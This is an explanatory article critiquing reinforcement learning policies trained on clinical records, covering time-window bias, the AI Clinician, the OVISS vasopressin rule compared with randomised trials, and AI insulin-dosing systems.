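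Averages easily break this condition. A patient whose pressure stays at 67 and one whose pressure falls from 84 to 75, 59 and then 50 both have an average of 67. If doctors give a vasopressor to 10% of patients like the first and 90% of patients like the second, the weights for a policy of always treating are 10 and 1.1. If the dataset records only the average, adding more patients won't recover this difference.

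### What the shift does not repair

The corrected pairing still misrepresents the invented patient. Its first row has a pressure of 72, then a vasopressor, then a pressure of 67. Because the collapse and the drug occurred in the same window, the collapse appears to follow the drug, as if the vasopressor had lowered the patient's blood pressure.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin, using 12,238 intensive-care patients from a newer version of the Boston database. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped it after a low one, typically 8 minutes later. After they sorted the data into fixed windows with the corrected pairing, the insulin change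 appeared before the reading that prompted it in more than 70% of these cases.

The short delays would produce about that figure. If windows start at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart will fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time, and in the same 4-hour window 94% of the time. Shorter windows make the reversal less common, but only windows no longer than the doctor's reaction time are sure to prevent it. For the invented patient, hourly windows with the corrected pairing would show the events in the right order (a pressure of 50, then a vasopressor, then a pressure of 72) because the 9:30 reading and the 10:00 dose fall in different hours.

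*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018), which appeared the same year as the AI Clinician, warned that averaging measurements over time can bias what a model learns about treatment. Schulam and Saria simulated a system with a known treatment effect, where treatment was more likely when recent measurements were low, and averaged the measurements over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps. Models trained on the two widest windows learned that treatment had the opposite of its true effect. A model that kept the exact times and values recovered the true effect. Averaging did no such damage when treatment did not depend on the measurements. The bias is therefore a form of confounding, because the averages discard the individual readings that led to treatment.

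### A simulated trial with insulin

Records cannot show how a policy trained on distorted data would perform, so Frost and colleagues ran a trial on virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. Their version had 30 patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test.

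A deliberately imperfect algorithm simulated the doctor, setting the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours in episodes of up to 48 hours. This produced 10 million steps of training data, which the researchers prepared in four ways. One version kept the real decision times. Another treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, even when the simulated doctor had left the rate alone. The other two averaged the data over 2-hour and 4-hour windows, with the corrected pairing.

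Frost and colleagues trained three methods on each version: simple imitation of the doctor, conservative Q-learning, and implicit Q-learning, which also keeps the policy close to recorded treatments. They trained each combination 50 times. The score rewarded glucose in the healthy range and heavily penalised extreme highs and lows.

With the real decision times, both forms of Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With 4-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the doctor whose decisions they had learned from, and scored up to 60% lower than when trained on the original data. Performance fell less with 2-hour windows, but still no policy was better than the doctor's. Treating every 10-minute step as a decision led to a modest improvement, but only with implicit Q-learning.

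The researchers then used fitted Q evaluation, as many studies of real patients do, to estimate each policy's value from the prepared data. For the Q-learning policies, the estimates were fairly accurate with the real decision times and with 10-minute steps. With the 2-hour and 4-hour windows, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the doctor's score for policies that actually only matched the doctor or did worse, so a team with only the windowed records would have seen a strong case for a human trial.

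To keep the real times, Frost and colleagues used a semi-Markov model, which allows the gap between decisions to vary. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of a treatment is the reward *r* plus γ times the value of the next state. Here it is

*r* + γ^Δ*t* × *V*(*s*′)

where Δ*t* is the time until the next decision and *r* is the reward collected in the meantime. With γ = 0.99 per 10-minute step, an insulin rate that stays in place for two hours gets a discount of 0.99¹², or 0.89. The algorithm thus learns that it may have to live with a dose for a long time.

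The trial is good evidence that dividing records into regular time windows can do serious harm and that standard evaluation can miss it. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is in sepsis, because the simulated doctor returned at random intervals, whereas real doctors return sooner when a patient is getting worse. The virtual patients also had only a few measurements each, and the dozens recorded in sepsis may offset some of the information lost by averaging. But the practice is widespread. Of the 50 medical studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had forced their data into regular intervals, and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records.

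### One, two, four or eight hours

Sun and Tang compared step sizes in real sepsis records, and their results illustrate how little those records can establish. They used the corrected pairing on 18,377 intensive-care stays. To make the comparison fair, they tested each policy on data divided into each step size, converting its doses where necessary. Scores are estimated survival rates in per cent, and the doctors scored 94.1. The table gives results from the more stable of their two training methods, with effective sample sizes (ESS) out of roughly 2,750 test patients.

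| Steps used in learning | Score on 1-hour data | ESS | Score on 4-hour data | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

The highest score is based on the fewest patients. On 4-hour data the policies are almost indistinguishable, and every confidence interval includes the doctors' score. Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours, which is sensible because longer windows hide detail, but these estimates are little evidence that patients would do better.

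Shorter time steps also make policies harder to evaluate. In the tuning data, no candidate policy had an effective sample size much above 80 with 1-hour steps, whereas some exceeded 350 with 8-hour steps. Researchers therefore have to choose between longer steps, which distort the record of treatment, and shorter steps, which leave few patients whose care matches the policy being evaluated.

### Patients who leave with the drug still running

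The end of the record can also mislead an algorithm. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions. They looked for patients for whom the policy's advice was surprising or the model's predicted outcomes were surprisingly good, then compared the model's simulations of those patients with the doctors' notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had almost finished giving her fluids and vasopressors, but the policy recommended restarting both at higher doses. Doctors had chosen that combination only six times out of 632 for patients in her state, and all six patients had survived. In some simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, which no doctor would allow because patients must first come off the drug and stay under observation.

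Such departures were common in the model. Among simulated patients who survived under the learned policy, 52.8% left with a vasopressor still running, compared with 4.9% of survivors in the training records. Ji and colleagues suspected two causes. The code recorded the highest dose in each 4-hour window, so a drug that doctors stopped early in the last window still counted as running. The code also cut every record off after 80 hours and added the patient's eventual survival or death as the next event. A patient still in intensive care at that point therefore seemed to go straight from treatment to the final outcome, and the model learned that this could happen at any time.

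This finding also weakens one of the replies in the 2019 dispute, in which Komorowski and colleagues defended their model by showing that simulated and real stays had similar average lengths. Ji and colleagues compared the full distributions and found a difference that the averages had concealed. Real stays clustered around a middle length, while the simulations produced far too many very short stays.

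### When care turns to comfort

Another patient in the same study had collapsed from the effects of advanced lung cancer. The model predicted survival in all five of its simulations, with limited fluids and vasopressors. In reality, 12 days after the data ended, the patient, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life, and he died soon after. The model had no information about the cancer or his wishes.

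Doctors in intensive care often stop vasopressors because they are withdrawing care. In a dose record, this looks the same as stopping because the patient has recovered. To remove such cases, the AI Clinician's code excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the data ended, and died within 24 hours. That rule misses people who die later. It also removes patients who died within that time because a doctor stopped the drug too soon, and it selects patients by what happened to them afterwards, which a target trial would not permit.

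The harm depends on how the algorithm learns. An algorithm trained to maximise survival may overestimate the danger of stopping a vasopressor, because deaths follow the withdrawal of care in the records. One trained to imitate doctors may learn to give less treatment to sicker patients. Suppose doctors give 0.35 units of a vasopressor to every moderately ill patient. They give 0.50 units to 60% of the most severely ill patients and switch the other 40% to comfort care, with no vasopressor. An algorithm that minimises its average squared error will predict 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 units for the severely ill, which is less than the moderately ill received and a dose that no patient was given.

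The 2026 audit *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* tested for this pattern using lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so a rising level should normally lead to more support. The researchers took real patients' records, replaced all the lactate values with a single level, left everything else unchanged, and noted what each model recommended. They did this for 15 levels, from very low to extremely high.

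Two models trained on the Boston data responded differently to rising lactate. The first imitated doctors and used each patient's earlier doses as input. Its recommended treatment fell to about 15% below the starting level as lactate rose, then partly recovered at the highest lactate values. The second combined imitation with conservative Q-learning and did not have earlier doses as input. Its recommended treatment rose steadily, by about 10%.

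The model that cut treatment scored better on standard measures. Its error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other model, and its fitted Q evaluation score was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. The low prediction error is not reassuring, because accurately copying withdrawal of care also lowers the error.

The researchers also lowered each patient's recorded blood pressure, either alone or together with a rise in heart rate and lactate, as happens when shock gets worse. The imitating model raised its vasopressor dose at almost the same rate in both cases. On newer records from the same hospital, it gave the sicker version of the patient less vasopressor than the version with low pressure alone.

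The audit shows that the imitating model gives dangerous advice, but not that comfort care is the reason. The records had no labels for the goals of care, so the researchers inferred the cause from the pattern. Their lactate test measured fluids and vasopressors together, and it raised lactate while keeping everything else the same, which may not happen in any real patient. The two models also differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference prevented the fault. A more direct test would be to retrain the imitating model without patients known to have chosen comfort care, but someone would have to identify those patients from the doctors' notes.

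## When to add vasopressin: a learned rule set against existing trials

The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. A later study examined the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine. Vasopressin is a hormone that tightens blood vessels through a different mechanism from norepinephrine. Patients in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses, often have too little of it. International guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine does not raise the pressure enough. They set no firm threshold, but note that some doctors add it when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min).

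In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a better rule for when to add vasopressin from patient records. They reported that patients died less often when their care matched the rule. Unlike the AI Clinician's policy, this result can be compared with randomised trials of the same drug, including a recent trial of early versus late starts.

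### One decision an hour

The team trained the algorithm on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They divided each stay into one-hour steps, beginning an hour after the onset of shock and ending after 120 hours at most. At each step, the algorithm used the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 changing measurements, such as blood pressure and lactate, to choose whether to start vasopressin. It did not choose a dose or decide when to stop. The policy therefore only determines when to start vasopressin, as it did with HIV drugs, which is far easier to study than a day of changing doses.

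According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review written for intensive-care doctors, the algorithm's reward subtracted 20 points for death and added one for each hour of survival. It added three points if the organ-failure score fell over the next six hours. It also added one point each for lower lactate over the next six hours, a lower norepinephrine dose over the next four, and a return of low blood pressure to at least 65 mmHg over the next four.

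A mixed reward gives the algorithm feedback every hour, whereas Komorowski's team had only one outcome per patient. But the small rewards can add up to outweigh a death. An hour in which the patient survives and the organ-failure score, lactate and norepinephrine dose all fall is worth six points, so four such hours are enough. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same survival score as one who dies after 44 hours. The scoring windows also overlap. If the algorithm scores changes over the next six hours at every step, it can count a single drop in the organ-failure score six times, for 18 points.

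The reward probably favours vasopressin too. The drug raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce the norepinephrine, and the algorithm earns a point for that reduction whether or not the patient is better off. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, suggest repeating the analysis with a reward in which the small points can never exceed the penalty for death.

### Nearly three times as many patients

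The team tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The table gives median doses and times at the start of vasopressin.

| Records | Patients | Doctors gave it | Rule recommended it | Norepinephrine dose, doctors | Norepinephrine dose, rule | Hours after onset, doctors | Hours after onset, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 4 | 5 |
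| 208 US hospitals | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 Pittsburgh-system hospitals | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 10,217 | 3,186 (31%) | 8,884 (87%) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |

The rule changes who gets vasopressin more than when they get it. Its median start time is only an hour earlier than the doctors', and in Boston it is an hour later. The medians also describe different groups, because most of the patients the rule would treat never received vasopressin from their doctors.

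The rule's estimated reward, using weighted importance sampling, was 31 points per patient higher than the doctors' (interval 15 to 52). On 628 California patients held out from training, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

The main result is an odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). The researchers treated each hour of each patient's stay as a separate observation, marked whether the doctor's action matched the rule, and used inverse-probability weights to adjust for the patient's condition. Where mortality is 40%, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower it to about 35%.

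Even without any confounding, adopting the rule would probably save fewer lives than that. The odds ratio compares care that matched the rule with care that didn't, and doctors already matched it some of the time, for instance in the early hours when neither they nor the rule would start the drug. The result also depended on the researchers' choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 an hour, which reduces the weight given to a death a day away from 79% to 29% of its full value, gave an odds ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The result was also not statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight.

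### What 338 patients have to stand for

Evaluating the policy requires evidence about starting vasopressin at a particular moment, often in patients who are not yet very ill. Of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, 2,362 received it at some point and only 338 in the recommended hour. Overlap, meaning that similar patients received different treatments, looks easier to satisfy if timing is ignored, because there are only two options and doctors in Boston gave vasopressin to about half their patients while doctors elsewhere gave it to about a quarter.

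Each of those 338 patients therefore has to represent about 26, and they may not be typical. The rule recommends vasopressin at a median organ-failure score of 7 and a lactate of 2.5, compared with 9 and 3.6 when doctors started it. A doctor who adds vasopressin at the earlier stage may have seen the patient's blood pressure falling within the hour, may be worried about the effect of more norepinephrine on the heart, or may work in a unit that starts all treatments early, and the reason isn't in the records.

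The hourly regression reduces the problem because patients can contribute some matching hours even if they don't match throughout. It still relies on large weights for rare decisions. The team capped the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some confounding. The Bottom Line objects that readers cannot tell how many weights the cap affected. It also objects that fitted Q-iteration, the learning method, had no penalty for choosing actions that doctors never took in a given state. The conservative methods described earlier were designed to add that penalty.

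### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of infection or on when doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues say that data on antibiotics, bacterial cultures and other vasopressors were also missing. Kalimouttou's team used several checks to judge whether missing data like these could explain the result.

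One was the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest strength of association that an unmeasured cause would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to explain a result away completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. If the result is below 1, the analyst inverts it before applying the formula. Here √0.81 is 0.90, which inverts to 1.11, and 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, the published figure. The same steps give 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, so unmeasured confounding of only that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

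Factors of this size are easy to imagine. Suppose 73% of patients whose care matched the rule got the right antibiotic promptly, compared with 50% of the others, and that mortality was 27% with prompt antibiotics and 40% without. Mortality would then be 30.5% in the first group and 33.5% in the second, an odds ratio of 0.87, even if vasopressin had no effect. A factor like good antibiotic care, which raises adherence to the rule and lowers mortality, can make the rule look beneficial when it isn't. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead describe the threat as a factor that raises both adherence and mortality, which would hide a benefit.

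We also can't tell from an E-value whether such a factor exists. In the NA-ACCORD study of HIV drugs, a similar calculation looked reassuring until the researchers adjusted for injection drug use.

Negative controls test for an association where there should be none. The team tested whether matching the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no drug could influence. It did not (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test might reveal a programming error, but it is nearly useless for detecting the confounding that matters here. Prompt antibiotics, for example, don't affect whether people die in odd or even hours either, so the test would find no association even if antibiotics had badly biased the main result. A useful negative control has to be affected by the same hidden causes suspected of biasing the main result.

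The other control was a rule that gives everyone vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Treatment that matched this rule had no clear link with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). Early vasopressin might really help or harm, so this isn't a true negative control, but it is more informative than the first because it shows that the method does not automatically find a benefit for rules that start early.

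Three simple rules, including one that adds vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7, did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that few doctors would use rules that start vasopressin so late, and propose a threshold of 0.25 as a fairer comparison.

### Comparing only patients who got the drug

The team also repeated the analysis in restricted groups, such as patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it, and found similar results. This restriction removes patients whose doctors withheld the drug for unrecorded reasons, such as a coming switch to comfort care. But it also selects patients by what happened to them later.

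Suppose vasopressin has no effect. Doctors give it early to 500 randomly chosen patients and withhold it at first from another 500. In each group, 60% of patients improve on norepinephrine and have a mortality of 20%, while the other 40% get worse and have a mortality of 60%. Overall mortality is 36% in both groups. In the second group, doctors give vasopressin only to the 200 patients who get worse. Comparing early with late recipients therefore shows a mortality of 36% against 60%, because the comparison excludes patients in the second group who improved and never received the drug.

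This weakens a 2026 study that seems to confirm OVISS. *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* compared patients who started vasopressin within six hours of their first norepinephrine with those who started between six and 24 hours. The odds ratio for death was 0.69 (0.61 to 0.79) in the Boston data and 0.81 (0.69 to 0.93) in the database of many US hospitals. The researchers, who present the study as a target trial emulation, began follow-up at six hours so that surviving until then would not count in favor of late starters. They also weighted patients by their condition during those six hours. But a patient who deteriorates in the tenth hour can look the same at hour six as one who recovers, and only the first will join the delayed group. The proper comparison is between starting now and waiting, and it includes everyone who waited, whether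 or not they later received vasopressin.

Care that matches a rule can be associated with survival even when the rule is quite different from the learned one. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) studied a protocol in a single intensive care unit that starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 and not before. Of 155 patients, 30.6% died when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it did not. The gap persisted after adjustment for severity, but some of it is probably confounding that the adjustment missed, because the group whose care followed the protocol includes patients who never reached 0.25, never got vasopressin and were less ill to begin with. The study also gives a reason for caution about early starts. Of the 19 patients who got the drug too soon under the protocol, 9 developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 5 of the 38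 from whom doctors withheld it too long, though these groups are very small.

Adjusting the reward for how ill each patient was at the start would be a further check on OVISS. In Rhee's stroke study, this adjustment removed most of the apparent gain.

### Does the rule travel?

The results from outside hospitals are the strongest part of OVISS. A rule from California that reflected only local habits should have failed in Pittsburgh, but the association with lower mortality was broadly similar in all three outside datasets. However, if doctors everywhere give vasopressin for the same unrecorded reasons, the same bias will appear in every dataset. When the researchers added hospital and unit characteristics to the Pittsburgh analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the interval (0.75 to 1.01) just included no effect. They called this consistent with the main result, which is fair with respect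 to the direction of the association.

The datasets may define the same variable differently. At the onset of shock, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on a ventilator but only 1% of the Boston patients. The patients can't have differed that much, so the two databases probably record ventilation differently, and the rule uses ventilation as an input. Murray and colleagues doubt that the Boston and multi-hospital databases can be used to identify septic shock reliably under the current definition. Even if the rule's advice were good, a hospital that installed it would need to check how its own inputs were recorded.

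### Two trials of a different question

Randomised trials had already tested vasopressin. VASST, published in 2008, enrolled 778 patients at 27 centres in Canada, Australia and the United States. The patients had needed at least 5 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, usually for six hours or more, according to Critical Care Reviews. Investigators randomly assigned them to receive either low-dose vasopressin or norepinephrine on top of their existing drugs, and neither doctors nor patients knew which. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

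Among patients with less severe shock, who were on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when they joined the trial, mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without. For an 80 kg patient, that threshold is 0.19 µg/kg/min, almost exactly the norepinephrine dose at which the OVISS rule typically starts vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of their rule, but the test for whether vasopressin's effect differed between less severe and more severe shock was inconclusive (*p* = 0.10).

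In VANISH, published in 2016, 409 British patients received either vasopressin or norepinephrine early in shock, and separately a steroid or a placebo. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* puts the median norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin at about 0.16 µg/kg/min. The OVISS rule would usually start vasopressin later than that. Mortality was no lower with vasopressin (30.9%) than with norepinephrine (27.5%). Fewer patients on vasopressin needed dialysis (25% against 35%), which fits the OVISS finding that dialysis was less common when care matched the rule.

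Both trials compared vasopressin with more norepinephrine. Neither assigned patients to start vasopressin earlier or later, so they don't settle the question OVISS tried to answer, which is when to start the drug in patients who may get it. They do make a large benefit less likely. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and related drugs, while OVISS's odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.9.

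Specialists interpret this evidence differently. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, acknowledged the disappointing trials but called OVISS "outstanding and well-designed" and cited it as support for earlier, individualized decisions. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, warned that OVISS does not show the algorithm decides better than clinicians.

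### A trial of early against late

A trial called VASSPR did randomise the timing, as Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho, all run by Intermountain Health, switched every month between two strategies. Nurses started vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. A random draw decided which strategy each hospital used first. Everyone with septic shock counted towards the strategy in force when they joined, including those who never needed vasopressin, so the selection in the invented example could not arise. An ethics board waived individual consent because both thresholds were within ordinary practice and doctors could depart from either.

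In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor recovery in a study of 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes the finding to Intermountain researchers, so the study is almost certainly VASSPR. The investigators had planned for 2,050 patients, enough to detect a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With nearly twice as many, they had a good chance of detecting a fall of about four percentage points.

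The trial's thresholds lie on either side of the typical doses in OVISS, 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for doctors. If starting earlier saved as many lives as OVISS and the 2026 emulation suggested, VASSPR should probably have detected the benefit, unless doctors often ignored the assigned threshold. The rule might still help where a blanket early start does not, because it selects patients by organ failure, lactate and time since onset as well as dose, but it treats 87% of patients and so leaves few out. The trial did not test the rule, but it makes a large benefit from the rule unlikely.

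Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that bedside use would require randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the team planned to introduce the model in clinical settings and then expand nationally. Syfrah lists a trial, with a completion date of May 2026, that used decision-support software to assign patients to early or late vasopressin. Its primary outcome is the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin began, so it measures whether software changes what doctors do. Like VASSPR, it compares early with late starts and would not settle whether this rule saves lives.

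A trial could settle this by randomising patients when the rule and the doctor disagree. Software would run the rule every hour for each patient on norepinephrine. The first time it recommended vasopressin and the doctor had not started it, the patient would be randomly assigned to start at once or to wait until norepinephrine reached 0.25. Doctors could refuse either option, for example if blood flow to the gut or fingers was already poor. The analysis would include every randomised patient, whether or not they received vasopressin, and compare mortality at 28 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 30%, the trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group. Unless their doctor refused, all the patients assigned to start at once would be treated in the hour the rule recommended. The outside records held 338 such patients.

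## From records to the bedside: insulin dosing and sepsis advice compared

Diabetes researchers have used patient records to develop systems that recommend insulin doses, and have tested them at the bedside, including in a randomised trial, whereas most sepsis policies have been tested only on records. Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many people with type 2 diabetes eventually need to inject it. Too little leaves their glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that a patient can lose consciousness and, rarely, die. The right dose differs between patients and changes over time, so hospital doctors keep adjusting it in response to finger-prick readings.

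### Practising on a simulated patient

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called RL-DITR, which learned from the records of 12,981 patients at two Shanghai hospitals. It combines a patient model, which predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, with a policy, which chooses the dose.

The team divided each day into seven periods, one before and one after each meal and one at bedtime. The patient model condenses a patient's history into a list of numbers called the state. It uses the state and a dose between 1 and 40 units to predict the next state, the next glucose reading and a reward between −1 and 1. Any reading below 3.9 mmol/L, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia, gets the lowest reward.

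During training, the policy proposes a dose before breakfast, the patient model predicts the reading after breakfast, the policy proposes the next dose, and so on through an imaginary day. This is the trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a bad dose harms only a simulated patient. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ *Rₜ* log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

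Here π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) is the probability that the policy gives dose *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, and *Rₜ* is the total reward from then on, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. A reading one day later therefore counts for about half as much as an immediate one (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Minimising the sum makes doses more likely if good readings followed them. The team applied the formula to both the recorded doses and those the policy tried on the patient model. They also added a penalty for departing from the doctor's recorded dose, which serves the same purpose as the conservative methods in sepsis research.

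The policy can exploit any mistake in its simulated patient. On patients held out from training, the model's glucose predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0). The model also learned from ordinary records, so confounding can affect it. If doctors gave more insulin to patients whose glucose was rising for unrecorded reasons, the model would underestimate how much insulin lowers glucose.

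Wang and colleagues' early tests mostly measured agreement with doctors. The policy's doses differed from the recorded ones by an average of 1.10 units, less than competing models' doses did, but a policy that copied doctors exactly would have had a difference of zero. The team also found that glucose control was best in patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, but in sepsis, even a policy that chose doses at random produced the same pattern.

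### Specialists as judges

RL-DITR and fifteen doctors then recommended doses for 40 past patients, and a panel of three specialists set a reference dose for each of 226 injections. RL-DITR missed the reference by 1.18 units on average. Doctors with one to three years of experience missed it by 1.46 units, those with four to seven years by 1.27, and those with eight or more by 0.95.

A second comparison used patients from another hospital. Specialists saw the system's plan beside the treating doctor's without knowing which was which, and they preferred the system's plan 64% of the time. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they preferred it 66% of the time.

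Specialists evidently liked the system's plans, but no patient in either comparison received its doses. The three specialists who set the reference doses worked at Zhongshan Hospital, one of the two hospitals that supplied the training data. Because the system was trained partly to imitate doctors at those hospitals, it should do well when their colleagues grade it.

In May 2022 endocrinologists at Zhongshan reviewed 40 of the system's plans for 20 current patients and used the plans they accepted. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they repeated the review and accepted more of the plans (77.5%). Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. More trust is good if the advice deserves it, but doctors who are used to a system may also check it less carefully.

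### Sixteen patients and no comparison group

Between June and October 2022, the team treated 16 patients at Zhongshan with RL-DITR for up to five days each. All gave written consent. The software read each patient's record and recommended doses. Doctors could adopt or reject each recommendation, and they adopted 90.2% of them.

Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below it hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

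The trial had a single arm, so it can't show how patients would have done without the system's advice. They were eating standard meals under close supervision, and their glucose would probably have improved with any competent doctor. To calculate how many patients they needed, the team estimated from earlier patients and published studies that doctors would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11. Glucose fell by exactly that amount with RL-DITR. The trial shows that the system can run on a ward without obvious harm, but gives no reason to think it doses better than a doctor.

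### The randomised trial tested a different system

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, added the missing comparison in a trial of 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. They randomly assigned 75 to doses recommended by an AI system called iNCDSS and 74 to doses chosen by senior endocrinologists. For five days, a sensor on each patient measured glucose continuously, but neither the patients nor the doctors used its readings.

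Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

This randomised trial does not appear to have tested RL-DITR, although six researchers are authors of both papers and Zhongshan took part in both trials. For the development of iNCDSS, Ying and colleagues cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and they do not cite the RL-DITR paper. Chen's team used XGBoost, which makes predictions by adding up many small decision trees, and trained it on 3,275 patients. The randomised trial also began enrolling in October 2021, a month before Zhongshan installed RL-DITR.

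The two systems are therefore almost certainly different, and the simpler one, which uses XGBoost, has better evidence. XGBoost normally learns to predict a recorded number, here apparently the insulin dose, and does not search for the sequence of doses with the highest reward. No randomised trial has shown that RL-DITR, which did use reinforcement learning, matches doctors.

iNCDSS had its own small trial first. Chen and colleagues treated 23 patients with it, and average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. They describe a single-arm study, but the registry entry they cite, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Insulin Titration System*, describes a randomised trial of 44 patients, half of them dosed by doctors.

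### What "not inferior" means

The 2025 trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether the new treatment was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Ying and colleagues set the margin at 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The system passed because the interval's lower end was −2.7 points, a loss of about 39 minutes a day, which was within the margin.

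The result does not prove that the system is better, because the interval includes zero. Nor does it prove that the two are equal, because the data are consistent with patients spending anywhere from 39 fewer minutes a day in the target range to almost two hours more. Whether a loss of up to 86 minutes would be acceptable is a medical judgement.

Anything that makes the two groups more alike helps a system pass a non-inferiority trial. In both groups, endocrinologists chose the type of insulin regimen before the comparison began, and other diabetes drugs stayed the same. Doctors also reviewed the system's advice, but they adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%), so their corrections can't explain much of the result. A non-inferiority trial also depends on the old treatment being good. The control doctors all had more than ten years of experience, which makes the comparison demanding. They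 were also co-authors and knew that their patients were in the control group.

The trial was too small to rule out rare harm. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but with no cases among 75 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. The trial's five days were also too short to learn whether patients have fewer of the complications that treatment is meant to prevent.

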